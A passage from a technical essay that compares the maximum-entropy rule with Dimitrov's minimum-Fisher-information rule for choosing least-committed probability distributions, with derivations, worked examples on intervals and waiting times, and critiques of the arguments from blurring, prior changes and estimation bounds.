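It can, however, be too weak to learn from. If the set includes every possible prior for a coin's chance of heads, it includes some that are almost certain the chance is tiny. After 100 heads, the probability of another head can still be anything from 0 to 1. Walley's remedy was to restrict the set with a number s. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of a head then lies between

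h/(n + s) and (h + s)/(n + s).

When s is 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any tosses and 0.98 to 1 after 100 heads. The gambler starts out uncommitted about the next toss and still learns, but someone has to choose s.

News can also make a set of probabilities less precise, whatever the news turns out to be. Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a coin of completely unknown bias, then reveals only whether the two results match. If they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's unknown chance of heads. If they differ, it equals the second coin's unknown chance of tails. Either way, a probability that was exactly 1/2 could now be anything from 0 to 1. A person who holds a set of probabilities can therefore know in advance that an opinion will become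 vaguer, much as Judy can know that her confidence in Blue will not fall.

The larger problem arises when the gambler has to act. If someone offers the £100 ticket on a six for £30, buying is better under some distributions in the set and refusing is better under others, so the set alone does not determine the choice. A gambler who guards against the worst case refuses to pay even £1. The philosopher Isaac Levi permits any choice that is best under at least one distribution in the set, which allows the gambler to pay £69 or to turn down the ticket at £1. The worst-case defence of maximum entropy solves this problem only for forecasts scored by log loss.

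A gambler who refuses a bet whenever the probabilities in the set disagree about it can also miss a certain profit. Suppose someone offers the gambler a £100 ticket on a six for £30 and then, separately, a £100 ticket against a six for £60. One of the two must pay, so buying both guarantees a profit of £10. Any single probability for a six makes at least one ticket worth buying, and the maximum-entropy value of 0.348 makes both worth buying. But the lower probabilities are 0 for a six and 0.3 against it, so a gambler who buys only below the corresponding prices of £0 and £30 turns down both offers. The philosopher Adam Elga used pairs of bets like this in 2010 to argue that a rational person's probabilities should be single numbers.

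## Minimising Fisher information under the same constraints

Dimitrov's alternative to maximising entropy is the minimum-Fisher rule, which chooses the density with the smallest Fisher information among those that satisfy the constraints. Fisher information depends on the density's slope, so the rule needs a continuous quantity, and the examples will have to be lengths and waiting times instead of the die.

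### From a parameter to a shift

Fisher information, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s, measures how sensitive the probabilities of observations are to a parameter. If an observation y has density p(y|θ) when the parameter is θ, the Fisher information about θ is

I(θ) = ∫ p(y|θ) (∂ ln p(y|θ)/∂θ)² dy.

For discrete outcomes, a sum replaces the integral. For the maximum-entropy die with parameter λ, ln p = −λf − ln Z. The derivative of ln p with respect to λ is F − f, so the Fisher information about λ is the variance of the score f, which is 2.30 when the expected score F is 4.5. If a small change in a parameter hardly changes any probability, the Fisher information is close to zero, and we can learn little about the parameter from observations.

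Now suppose that an instrument adds an unknown constant θ to every reading, on top of a random error with density p. A reading y then has density p(y − θ), and changing θ slides the curve along without changing its shape. The derivative of ln p(y − θ) with respect to θ is −p′/p, where p′ is the slope of the density at y − θ. Writing x for y − θ gives

I(p) = ∫ p′(x)²/p(x) dx.

This is the Fisher functional, which no longer involves the parameter and depends only on the shape of the density. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2012), in *Fisher information and the central limit theorem*, apply the formula only to absolutely continuous densities, which have no jumps and can be recovered by integrating their derivatives. They set the functional to infinity for every other distribution.

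Entropy measures how widely a density spreads, and the Fisher functional measures how steep it is. Stretching a density to ten times its width changes both, adding 2.30 to the entropy and dividing the functional by 100. But multiplying the standard normal density by 1 + 0.1 sin(100x) adds fine ripples a tenth as high as the curve. The ripples lower the entropy only from 1.419 to 1.416, because they barely move the probability, but they raise the functional from 1 to about 51, because their sides are steep.

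A small functional guarantees a wide spread. Bobkov and colleagues show that a density never exceeds the square root of its functional. If the functional is 0.01, the density is at most 0.1 everywhere, so the entropy is at least −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The converse fails because, as the ripples show, a density can have almost the largest possible entropy and still have a large functional.

This sensitivity to slope is useful when the aim is a smooth curve. In *Closed-Form Information-Theoretic Roughness Measures for Mixture Densities*, Hanebeck, Frisch and Prossel use Fisher information as a measure of roughness to select the smoothest density that fits given samples or averages. Prossel and Hanebeck use the same idea to estimate densities in *Spline-Based Density Estimation Minimizing Fisher Information*. The smoothest density may not be the least committed one, however.

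### The minimising equation

The functional is easier to minimise if we write the density as a square, p = ψ². Then p′ = 2ψψ′, so p′²/p = 4ψ′², and

I(p) = 4 ∫ ψ′(x)² dx.

The density can no longer be negative, whatever ψ is. Suppose the expectation of some quantity C(x) must equal c. With a multiplier λ for this constraint and a multiplier E for the total probability, the expression to minimise is

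4 ∫ ψ′² dx + λ(∫ Cψ² dx − c) − E(∫ ψ² dx − 1).

Changing ψ by a small function η changes the first term by 8 ∫ ψ′η′ dx. Integration by parts turns this into −8 ∫ ψ″η dx, if η is zero at the ends of the range. The whole expression therefore changes by

2 ∫ η(−4ψ″ + λCψ − Eψ) dx.

At the minimum this must be zero for every η, so

−4ψ″ + λCψ = Eψ.

This equation has the form of the Schrödinger equation. Under the maximum-entropy rule, the probability at a point depends only on the value of f there, apart from the constant Z. In this equation, however, ψ″ links each point to its neighbours, so the solution at one point depends on C everywhere and on the conditions at the ends of the range.

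Farokhi (2019), in *Taking a Lesson from Quantum Particles for Statistical Data Privacy*, derives the equation with both multipliers. Dimitrov's 2007 version has no Eψ term. If only the range is known, it reduces to ψ″ = 0, whose solutions are straight lines, which cannot be zero at both ends of an interval and positive between them.

For each λ, the equation usually has many solutions, each with its own E. The one to take is the solution with the lowest E, because it alone has no zeros inside the range. To see that it gives the minimum, let p* = ψ² be this solution and q any other feasible density with a finite functional. Write √q as gψ, which is possible because ψ is never zero inside the range. Substituting this into the functional, integrating by parts and using the equation for ψ gives

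I(q) = E − λc + 4 ∫ ψ²g′² dx.

For p* itself, g is 1 and the last term is zero, so I(p*) = E − λc. Rewriting the last term with the two densities gives

I(q) − I(p*) = ∫ q (d ln(q/p*)/dx)² dx.

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p* are the same, so p* is the unique minimiser. The identity H(p*) − H(q) = D(q‖p*) showed in the same way that the maximum-entropy solution is the unique maximiser. An analyst can again stop after finding one positive solution that meets the constraints.

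The rule also fails in some of the same cases. On the whole line with no constraint, a normal density with a standard deviation of 100 has a Fisher information of 0.0001, and widening the density brings this as close to zero as one likes without reaching it. Fixing the mean does not help, because an analyst can widen the density around the same mean. Farokhi and Sandberg (2018), in *Ensuring Privacy with Constrained Additive Noise by Minimizing Fisher Information*, met this problem when choosing random noise for a server to add to its answers about a private database, such as records of household electricity use. Without a limit, the best noise would have infinite variance and make the answers useless, so they limited either its range or its variance.

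### When the variance is known

If the variance σ² is known and x can be any real number, the two rules agree. The proof starts from an integral that cannot be negative, because its integrand is a density times a square:

∫ p (p′/p + (x − μ)/σ²)² dx ≥ 0,

where μ is the mean. Expanding the square gives

I(p) + (2/σ²) ∫ (x − μ)p′ dx + 1/σ² ≥ 0.

By integration by parts, the remaining integral is −∫ p dx, or −1. Hence

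I(p) ≥ 1/σ².

Statisticians use this inequality to bound the precision of any estimate of a shift. Equality holds only if p′/p = −(x − μ)/σ² everywhere, which makes ln p a quadratic and p the normal density. As with entropy, fixing only the variance leaves the mean μ undetermined.

The minimising equation gives the same answer. When C = (x − μ)², λ = 1/σ⁴ and E = 2/σ², a solution is ψ = exp(−(x − μ)²/(4σ²)), up to a constant factor. The functional then equals E − λσ² = 1/σ².

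Bobkov and colleagues also cite an inequality of Stam's that connects the two measures. For densities on the whole line with a given variance σ², entropy falls short of the normal density's by at most ½(σ²I − 1). A density whose Fisher information is within 10 per cent of the minimum therefore has an entropy within 0.05 of the maximum. But a density that approximately maximises entropy might still have the ripples.

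### A known range and nothing else

Suppose we know only that x lies between −1 and 1. Maximum entropy gives the uniform density, which is flat inside the interval. If Fisher information were integrated only over the inside of the interval, it would be zero for the uniform density, and both rules would choose that density.

But the functional is an integral over the whole line, and the density is zero outside the interval, so the uniform density jumps from 0 to ½ at one edge and back to 0 at the other. If we replace each jump with a linear change in ψ over a short distance w, the functional is about 4/w when w is small, or roughly 400 when w is 0.01, and it grows without limit as w shrinks. *Total variation bounds for Schrödinger–Föllmer sampling of boundary-vanishing densities* (2026) gives the uniform density as its example of why a density has to vanish at the boundary. It adds that blending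 in another density to make the result positive does not remove the jump.

The density must also approach zero at the edges faster than a straight line does. The triangular density 1 − |x| is zero at both edges, but p′²/p is 1/(1 − |x|), whose integral is infinite. Bobkov and colleagues prove that if a density with finite Fisher information is zero at a point and differentiable there, its slope at that point is also zero. One of their examples, rescaled to this interval, is (15/16)(1 − x²)², which has Fisher information of exactly 10.

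The best density does only slightly better. There is no constraint on an expectation, so λ is zero and the equation is −4ψ″ = Eψ, with ψ = 0 at both edges. Its solutions are sine and cosine waves that fit a whole number k of half-waves into the interval, with E = k²π². The lowest has k = 1, so

p(x) = cos²(πx/2), with a functional of π², or 9.87.

Bercher and Vignat (2009), in *On minimum Fisher information distributions with restricted support and fixed variance*, give this solution, and Farokhi and Sandberg prove that it is the best noise for an interval of any length once they have stretched it to fit. The four densities compare as follows:

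| Density on [−1, 1] | Entropy | Fisher functional | Probability of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.693 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Triangular | 0.500 | infinite | 0.75 |
| (15/16)(1 − x²)² | 0.425 | 10 | 0.79 |
| cos²(πx/2) | 0.386 | 9.87 | 0.82 |

In this table, the order by entropy is the reverse of the order by functional, apart from the tie at infinity. Someone who knows only the range of a length would be expressing strong opinions about it by using the minimum-Fisher density. If the range is 0 to 2 metres, this density gives a probability of 0.41 to a length between 0.5 and 1 metre, compared with 0.25 for the uniform density. It gives only 0.0016 to a length within 10 centimetres of either end, compared with 0.10 for the uniform density.

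The functional also depends on how a density's values are arranged along the interval. If we cut the cos² curve in the middle and swap the halves, we get sin²(πx/2), which is zero in the middle and highest at the edges. Its entropy is still 0.386, because entropy depends only on how much of the interval has each density value. The functional becomes infinite, because the curve now jumps from 0 to 1 at the edges.

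Bercher and Vignat also fix the variance within the interval. The cos² density has a variance of 0.131, so requiring that value doesn't change the solution. For much smaller variances, the solution is close to a normal density and the edges barely affect it. For large variances it has two peaks, because a density that must be zero at ±1 can have a large variance only if it is concentrated just inside the edges. They put the change from one peak to two at 0.131, where λ changes sign. But just above that value E is still positive and λ is negative, so ψ″ is negative throughout the interval and the curve still has one peak. The second peak appears only when E reaches zero, at a variance of about 0.18. The maximum-entropy density keeps its single peak until the variance reaches ⅓, when it becomes uniform. At a variance of 0.25, then, the maximum-entropy density is highest in the middle of the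 interval, where the density that minimises the functional has a dip.

### A positive quantity with a known mean

For the bus with an expected wait of 10 minutes, maximum entropy gave the exponential density. This density jumps from zero to its highest value at a wait of zero, so its Fisher information is infinite.

With C = x, the minimising equation is −4ψ″ + λxψ = Eψ, with ψ = 0 at x = 0. Its solutions come from the Airy function Ai, which satisfies Ai″(z) = z Ai(z), dies away for large positive z, and oscillates for negative z. Its first zero below the origin is at z = −2.338. Placing that zero at the edge gives

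ψ(x) ∝ Ai(kx − 2.338), with λ = 4k³ and E = 4k² × 2.338.

The mean μ fixes k. Stretching a density by a factor t multiplies its mean by t and divides its functional by t². Because the solution minimises I plus λ times the mean, a slight stretch cannot change that sum at first order, so λμ = 2I. Combining this with I = E − λμ gives E = 3I, and hence

kμ = (2/3) × 2.338 = 1.559 and I = (16/27) × 2.338³/μ² = 7.57/μ².

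For the bus, the two rules lead to very different expectations:

| | Maximum entropy | Minimum Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable wait | 0 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Standard deviation | 10 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Probability of waiting under 1 minute | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| Probability of waiting over 30 minutes | 0.050 | 0.00025 |

The minimum-Fisher density assigns very low probability to both a very short wait and a very long one. But an expected wait of 10 minutes is no evidence against a bus that comes within a minute. The edge condition accounts for much of the low probability of a short wait. Long waits are improbable because the squared Airy function falls faster than the exponential far from the edge.

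This second difference is easier to see in a problem without an edge. Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues looked for noise that protects a database when it answers many queries, each of which depends only slightly on any one person's data. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that, in this limit, the best noise for a given cost is the one with the smallest Fisher functional. This noise is normal when the cost is x², but when the cost is |x|, its density is again a squared Airy function, now on the whole line and with a rounded peak at zero.

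Maximising entropy with the expectation of |x| fixed at c gives exp(−|x|/c)/(2c) instead, two exponential curves that meet in a sharp point. Its Fisher information is 1/c², compared with 0.627/c² for the squared Airy function and 0.637/c² for a normal density with the same expectation of |x|. The minimum-Fisher solution is therefore nearly normal even though the constraint does not involve the variance. *Minimizing Fisher information with absolute moment constraints* (Ernst, 2017) treats the more general problem in which the mean and the expectation of some power of |x| are known.

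### A positive quantity with a known mean square

Suppose instead that we know the expected square of a positive quantity, s². Maximum entropy gives the right-hand half of a normal density, again highest at the edge. The minimising equation with C = x² and ψ = 0 at the edge has the lowest solution

p(x) ∝ x² exp(−3x²/(2s²)), with a functional of 9/s².

This is a chi density with three degrees of freedom, the distribution of the length of a vector whose three components are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance. Values below s/4 have probability 0.02, compared with 0.20 under the half-normal density. On the whole line, the smallest value of the functional for the same expected square is 1/s², so the edge condition makes the minimum nine times as large.

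Bercher and Vignat present this density as the solution for a fixed variance, with a product of Fisher information and variance of 9 − 24/π, or about 1.36. This is wrong, because the chi density with four degrees of freedom is also positive only on the half-line and has a product of 1.16. A normal density centred far from the edge, with its tail trimmed smoothly to zero, brings the product as close to 1 as one likes, but only a full normal density reaches 1. So if only the variance is known, no density on the half-line minimises Fisher information. None maximises entropy either, because the same trimmed densities come as close as one likes to the normal density's entropy without reaching it.

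The mistake comes from the choice of origin. Bercher and Vignat set up the equation with squared distances from the mean, but then put the edge at the point from which they measure, so they fix the expected square about the edge instead of the variance. *Generalized Cramér-Rao relations for non-relativistic quantum systems* (Dehesa, Plastino and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to regions of any dimension. It also uses the word "variance", but defines it as the expected square about the origin, and with that definition the chi density is the correct answer for the half-line.

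### Whether the edges should count

In two of the three problems, the rules disagree only because of the edge condition. If the functional counted only slopes inside the permitted range, the minimum-Fisher rule would choose the uniform density on the interval and the half-normal density for a known mean square, as maximum entropy does. In the bus problem, the rules would still disagree. The minimum-Fisher density would be half of the rounded Airy curve, with a functional of 0.627/μ², compared with 1/μ² for the exponential density that maximum entropy chooses.

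Bercher and Vignat show that the inequality I ≥ 1/σ² can fail if one ignores the jump at the edge but still treats the functional as Fisher information about a shift. For a suitable density on the half-line, the product of the functional and the variance is only 0.36. The proof of the inequality uses integration by parts over the whole line and omits the term that a jump adds. The density must therefore have no jump at the edge if the functional is to keep its meaning as Fisher information about a shift.

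Farokhi and Sandberg have a good reason to require that the density fall to zero at its edges. Their noise hides an unknown number, and the edges of the noise move with that number, so a sharp edge would help reveal it. By contrast, a length known to lie between 0 and 2 metres has fixed limits. Assigning it the cos² density treats those limits as though they could move, and the low probability near the ends comes from that assumption rather than from anything known about the length.

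## Least committed as least sensitive to disturbance

Slightly blurring or shifting a density changes it little if its Fisher functional is small, and the arguments for the minimum-Fisher rule start from this property. Dimitrov argued from blurring in 2007 and from changes of prior in 2012. The physicist Marcel Reginatto argued from small shifts in 1999, with a more modest aim.

### Blurring the variable

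Coarse-graining a distribution means measuring the variable less finely, for example by rounding a length to the nearest centimetre, or adding a little noise to it. Dimitrov makes two assumptions about it:

- Every distribution has an information content, which is never negative. The contents of two distributions differ by the Rényi distance between them, or by a blend of such distances.
- Coarse-graining lowers the information content.

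The information lost is then the distance between the original density and the blurred one. A density with little information can lose only a little, so Dimitrov looks for the least informative density by choosing the feasible one that coarse-graining changes least.

The Rényi distance of order q between densities p and r is

D_q(p‖r) = ln(∫ p^q r^(1−q) dx)/(q − 1),

which approaches relative entropy as q approaches 1. To apply it, suppose that the noise has mean zero and a small variance v, and that on one occasion it shifts the density by h. For small h, p(x + h) is about p + hp′ + ½h²p″. When we substitute this into the integral, the terms in p′ and p″ alone vanish, because a shift leaves the total probability at 1. Only the square of p′ remains:

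∫ p(x)^q p(x + h)^(1−q) dx ≈ 1 + ½q(q − 1)h² I(p),

where I(p) is the Fisher functional. Taking the logarithm and dividing by q − 1 gives ½qh²I(p), and averaging over the noise replaces h² with v:

distance ≈ ½qv I(p).

Dimitrov's version omits the ½, which doesn't change the rule. For a normal density with standard deviation 1 and noise with variance 0.01, the distance is 0.005 at order 1 and 0.010 at order 2.

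Changing the order only multiplies the distance by a constant, so every Rényi distance ranks densities the same way. This is an advantage over Rényi's entropy, where changing the order changed the price of the gambler's ticket from £37 to £31. But the expansion needs conditions. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) proves it for any parameter, not only a shift, assuming the densities are sufficiently regular.

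Densities with edges can break that assumption. If we shift the density cos²(πx/2) on the interval from −1 to 1, part of the original lies where the shifted copy is zero, so every Rényi distance of order 1 or more is infinite, however small the shift. The expansion holds only for orders below 1. The same problem arises in the bus example, so the claim that the order doesn't matter fails in problems where the two rules give different answers.

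### Blurring by an unknown amount

The calculation has another peculiarity. It compares joint densities of the value and the noise, which amounts to comparing p with a copy shifted by a known h and then averaging the distances. Someone who reads a blurred measurement does not know h. The density of the reading is an average of shifted copies, in which shifts to the left and right largely cancel, leaving p + ½vp″. A small change δp puts two densities at a distance of about ½q ∫ (δp)²/p dx, so the distance between the original density and the blurred one is about

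(qv²/8) ∫ p″(x)²/p(x) dx.

This is proportional to v² instead of v, and contains the curvature of the density instead of its slope. The normal density provides a check. *Measurement uncertainty relations for position and momentum* (2017) evaluates the effect of normal noise by the relative entropy between a normal density and its disturbed version. For a standard deviation of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, it is 0.000025, about 1/200 of the distance between the joint densities.

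The curvature formula also selects different densities from the maximum-entropy and minimum-Fisher rules. Among densities with variance 1, both rules select the normal density, for which the integral of p″²/p is 2. For Student's t density with 20 degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, the tails are slightly heavier and the integral is 1.87. Slight blurring therefore changes this t density less than it changes the normal density.

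Dimitrov was right not to use this distance, because it cannot be a loss of information. If blurring reduces an information content, the total loss must be the same whether the noise is added all at once or in n small steps. With a distance proportional to v², n steps of variance v/n add up to only 1/n of the distance for one step of variance v, and this total approaches zero as n grows. Dimitrov introduces the joint densities as a simplification, but they give a distance proportional to v, which adds up correctly.

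### De Bruijn's identity

A better reason for a loss proportional to v comes from a result named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. When someone adds normal noise to a quantity, its entropy grows at half the Fisher functional per unit of added variance:

dH/dv = ½ I(p).

*Entropic Isoperimetric and Cramér–Rao Inequalities for Rényi–Fisher Information* (Wu and Yu, 2025) starts from the heat equation, ∂p/∂v = ½p″, which describes how the noise spreads the density. Differentiating the entropy −∫ p ln p dx with respect to v and substituting this equation gives −½ ∫ p″ ln p dx, which becomes ½ ∫ p′²/p dx after integration by parts.

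Rioul (2007), in *Information Theoretic Proofs of Entropy Power Inequalities*, proves that the rate at which entropy grows at zero noise depends only on the variance of the noise, not its shape, even if the noise takes just two values. He also shows that the gain in entropy equals the mutual information between the noise and the blurred value, which is the average amount the reading tells someone about the noise. This explains why steep densities are sensitive. If a density drops sharply to zero at 2 metres, a reading of 2.01 metres shows that the noise was positive.

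With de Bruijn's identity, the coarse-graining argument can define information as lack of Shannon entropy. Slight blurring then destroys ½vI(p) of it, so the minimum-Fisher density loses the least. The gain in entropy also stays finite for densities with edges, so the infinite distances no longer matter.

The price is that the result now depends on Shannon's entropy, whose special status Dimitrov disputes. Wu and Yu show that the Rényi entropy of order q grows at the rate

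½q ∫ p′² p^(q−2) dx / ∫ p^q dx,

which is half the Fisher functional only when q is 1. For order 2, the rate is ∫ p′² dx divided by ∫ p² dx. On the interval from −1 to 1, the density that minimises this rate is proportional to cos(πx/2), not to its square. It approaches zero in a straight line at each edge, so its Fisher functional is infinite. Rényi distances of different orders agree about which density is least sensitive, but Rényi entropies do not.

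### Losing least and having least

Dimitrov still has to show that the density with the smallest loss also has the smallest information content. He writes the loss as a function of the content alone and notes that the loss must approach zero when the content does. This limit is not enough, because he also needs the loss to rise with the content and to be the same for any two densities with the same content.

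Shannon's entropy violates both requirements. Suppose we know only that a length lies between 0 and 2 metres, and we blur it with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The uniform density starts with more entropy than the minimum-Fisher density, 0.693 compared with 0.386, so it carries less information. The blur adds about 0.0090 to the entropy of the uniform density and about 0.0005 to that of the minimum-Fisher density. The uniform density therefore loses more information, although it had less to begin with, and it still has the higher entropy afterwards.

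No information content can satisfy Dimitrov's first assumption for all distributions, so the assumption is not a reason to exclude this example, even though differences in Shannon entropy are not Rényi distances. Consider a three-sided die with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and the two other dice obtained by moving the ½ to another face. By symmetry, each pair of these dice is equally far apart under every Rényi distance. To satisfy the assumption, their information contents would have to be three numbers that all differ from one another by the same positive amount, which is impossible. The same argument applies to a density made of three separate bumps.

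The minimum-Fisher rule is also weak because it measures sensitivity only to infinitesimal noise. Once the noise reaches a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the order has reversed, and from there on a little more noise changes the uniform density less than the minimum-Fisher density. At 20 centimetres, the Fisher functional of the blurred uniform density has fallen to about 4.5 per square metre. The blurred minimum-Fisher density has a variance of 0.171 square metres, so its functional is at least 1/0.171, or about 5.9 per square metre.

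Rioul gives a formula that covers all amounts of noise together. If p_v is the density p after adding normal noise of variance v, and p has a finite variance, then

H(p) = ½ ln(2πe) − ½ ∫₀^∞ (I(p_v) − 1/(1 + v)) dv.

The term 1/(1 + v) is the same for every p and keeps the integral finite. The density with the largest entropy therefore has the smallest total sensitivity, integrated over all noise levels. Someone who wants an opinion robust to blurring, but does not know how much blurring to expect, has as good a reason to maximise entropy as to minimise the Fisher functional.

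### Changing the prior

In 2012, Dimitrov derived the same rule differently. He shows that changing the prior multiplies each inferred probability by its own factor, which typically differs from 1 by order 1/m after m measurements. Because the choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, he looks for the probabilities that such changes disturb least.

Suppose a change of prior multiplies the density p by 1 + ε(x). The distance between the old and new densities is about ½q ∫ ε²p dx. If ε has the same size everywhere, this distance is the same for all densities. If the size of ε varies, the distance is smallest when all the probability lies where ε is smallest in size, so the least sensitive density depends entirely on the disturbance. Dimitrov accepts that robustness against disturbances in general does not single out any density.

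He then restricts the disturbances to those that most affect the expectation of the measured quantity. He argues that these change the expectation but preserve the total probability, the variance and all the higher cumulants, which also describe the density's shape. He conjectures that, under suitable boundary conditions, only shifting the whole density does this. Robustness against shifts then leads to the Fisher functional.

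Dimitrov does not prove the conjecture, and it is false in general. It is true when the cumulants determine the density. But a lognormal density shares all its cumulants with other densities, so one can change its expectation and preserve its other cumulants without just shifting it. When a quantity has a known range, the cumulants do determine the density, but shifting the density moves part of it outside that range.

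The more serious problem is that other disturbances can change the expectation more than a shift of the same size. The expectation changes most when δp is proportional to (x − μ)p, where μ is the mean. This raises the density on one side of the mean and lowers it on the other, by a fraction proportional to the distance from the mean. It is equivalent to a shift only for a normal density. Changing the expectation by h in this way moves the density a distance of ½qh²/σ², where σ² is the variance, compared with ½qh²I(p) for a shift. The most robust density would therefore be the one with the largest variance. For a length between 0 and 2 metres, the rule would put half the probability at each end.

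Changes of prior do not usually act as shifts either. For example, after a single throw of six, Dimitrov's two priors give probabilities of 2/7 and 3/8 for another six. Switching from the first prior to the second lowers the probability of each other face from 1/7 to 1/8 and adds the total reduction to the probability of a six. This raises the expected score from 3.86 to 4.13, but the distribution does not move along the scale, and its variance also changes.

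Dimitrov also allows the size of the shift to vary along the range, so that δp is ε(x)p′(x), with ε now a length. The distance becomes ½q ∫ ε²p′²/p dx, and he states that it cannot exceed

½q ∫ ε² dx × I(p).

This cannot be right, because changing the unit of length changes the bound but not the distance. For example, suppose a normal density has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and ε is a small constant in two very short intervals centred 0.14 metres either side of the mean, and zero elsewhere. The distance is then about three times the supposed bound in metres, but well below it in centimetres. The correct bound replaces the integral of ε² with the largest value of ε², and the distance reaches this bound when ε is constant, which is a rigid shift. The minimum-Fisher density then has the smallest worst case, so this part of the argument holds once the slip is corrected, although the restriction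 to shifts still lacks a justification.

### A rule for the die

The faces of a die cannot slide continuously, so Dimitrov moves a small fraction of each outcome's probability to the next outcome. The distribution that changes least is then the one that minimises

Σ pᵢ²/pᵢ₊₁.

He recognises that the rule needs conditions on the first and last outcomes, because a six has no next face. He does not say what those conditions are, although the result depends on them.

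Suppose we treat the outcomes as a circle, so that the one follows the six. The sum is then equal to

1 + Σ (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁)²/pᵢ₊₁,

a discrete counterpart of the Fisher functional, with differences between neighbours in place of slopes. It is smallest when all the faces have the same probability, so the rule gives the fair die when nothing else is known. But the circle makes six and one neighbours, which is unnatural for a score. If the expected score is slightly above 3.5, the minimum gives the five a larger increase in probability than the six, by nearly 30 per cent, because the six has to stay close to the one.

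If we instead leave out the term for the six, the rule leads to certainty. The disturbance moves probability from each face to the next, so a die that always shows a six has nothing to move. We can bring the sum arbitrarily close to zero by giving the lower faces tiny, rapidly decreasing probabilities. If we add an imaginary seventh face with zero probability, as the edge condition for densities might suggest, the sum is infinite for every distribution. Avoiding division by zero would require the six to have zero probability, then the five, and so on down to the one.

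So the same rule can favour complete uncertainty, complete certainty or nothing at all, depending on how one treats the ends.

### Stability instead of information

One can describe a cloud of classical particles by its density and velocity and derive their motion from a single expression, the Lagrangian. Adding a suitable multiple of the Fisher functional to the Lagrangian turns the classical equations into the Schrödinger equation. In *Hydrodynamical formulation of quantum mechanics, Kähler structure, and Fisher information*, Reginatto (1999) set out to explain why minimising Fisher information has this effect.

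Reginatto rejects the reading of the method as a variant of maximum entropy, though he finds it tempting. He takes Shore and Johnson's result to rule out a second principle of inference of the same kind. The gap Uffink found in their proof does not change this, because the Fisher functional already fails subset independence.

Reginatto instead proposes stability as the criterion. When the coordinates shift by a small amount h, the relative entropy between the shifted density and the original is about ½h²I(p). Describing the change therefore takes the least additional information for the minimum-Fisher density. Reginatto's argument uses the same expansion as Dimitrov's but avoids its weakest step, the inference that a stable density contains little information.

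He also explains that requiring stability is sensible, and should work, if the density describes the equilibrium of an underlying random process. David Bohm and Jean-Pierre Vigier proposed a model of quantum mechanics of this kind in 1954, and Edward Nelson proposed another in 1966. In such models, something keeps disturbing the particles, and a density that changed greatly under each disturbance would not last. Reginatto adds that only experiments can decide whether the models are correct.

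Yang (2023), in *Quantum Theory from a Principle of Least Distinguishability*, develops the idea by replacing the fixed shift with random fluctuations. He minimises the sum of two terms, one for the relative entropy between the densities with and without fluctuations and one for the action, the quantity from which classical mechanics derives a particle's path. With generalised relative entropies, he derives generalised Schrödinger equations whose parameters depend on the order of the entropy. The factor q drops out for Dimitrov because only the ranking of feasible densities matters, but in Yang's theory it changes the weight of the relative entropy against the action.

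The physical justification does not carry over to an opinion about an ordinary length. The cos² density describes the position of a quantum particle in its lowest energy state between two walls. A plank whose length is between 0 and 2 metres is not in equilibrium with anything that shifts its length, and an opinion about its length does not have to be insensitive to such shifts.

### Insensitive opinions that are still committed

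Insensitivity does rule out commitment to fine detail that the known facts don't support. Someone who adopts the standard normal density with fine ripples gives odds of about 11 to 9 in favour of the top of a ripple near the centre over a point only 0.03 away. Knowing the mean and variance is no reason to offer such odds, and a slight error in the position of the scale would reverse them. The Fisher functional penalizes ripples heavily, so it is useful to someone who trusts a measurement only to a limited precision and does not want fine detail in the density to affect decisions.

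An opinion can also be insensitive because it is dogmatic. Changing a prior multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. A gambler who is certain of a six therefore remains certain under every disturbance of this kind. Robustness to the prior is valuable when it comes from plenty of data, but this gambler's robustness comes from ruling out the other five faces.

The density for the plank combines both effects. It falls to zero so gently that moving the limits by a centimetre would hardly matter, even though the limits are all the person knows. But it also concentrates the probability in the middle of the range, and the person knows nothing that favours the middle.

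## Least committed as hardest to locate

Dimitrov has another reason for calling the minimum-Fisher density the least committed, which does not depend on blurring or changes of prior. When a density has little Fisher information, even the best method of estimating its position from observations performs badly. Statisticians have proved exact results of this kind, some long before Dimitrov wrote.

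### The Cramér-Rao bound

Suppose again that an instrument adds an unknown constant θ to random errors with density p, and that an analyst takes n independent readings y₁ to yₙ. An estimator is a formula T that turns the readings into a guess at θ. It is unbiased if its expectation equals θ whatever θ happens to be. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives

E(TS) = 1, where S = −Σ p′(yᵢ − θ)/p(yᵢ − θ).

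S has expectation zero, because sliding the density leaves the total probability at 1, and its variance is nI(p), because each reading contributes I(p). The expectation of TS is therefore the covariance of T and S. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so

var(T) ≥ 1/(n I(p)).

This is the Cramér-Rao bound. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, it equals σ²/n, which is the variance of the average reading.

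If the errors are uniform between −1 and 1 millimetre, the functional is infinite and the bound is zero. Bercher and Vignat explain that sharp edges help because the smallest reading approaches the left-hand edge of the density as readings accumulate, which reveals where the density lies. After 100 readings, the midpoint between the smallest and the largest has a standard deviation of 0.014 millimetres. If the errors have the cos² density on the same interval, no unbiased estimator from 100 readings has a standard deviation below 0.032 millimetres.

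Dimitrov concludes that the most efficient estimator, "whether it actually exists or not", performs worst on the minimum-Fisher density. He needs this qualification because the errors must be normal for an unbiased estimator to attain the bound exactly. For other smooth densities, the maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the θ that makes the readings most probable, typically approaches the bound as n grows.

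The order can be different when there are few readings. With one reading, an analyst can do no better than report it, perhaps after a fixed correction, so the variance of the error is the variance of p. This is 0.333 for the uniform density and 0.131 for the cos² density, so the uniform density is harder to locate. If we compare the best estimators among those that shift by the same amount as the readings, the uniform density remains harder for up to 12 readings. The cos² density is harder from 17 readings on, and possibly sooner.

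Another difficulty is that Dimitrov's reading makes sense only when the density's position is unknown. Someone who adopts a density for the length of a plank has already decided where that density lies, so there is no position left to estimate. If the task is to predict the length itself, the hardest density is again the one with the largest variance.

### Errors that are nearly normal

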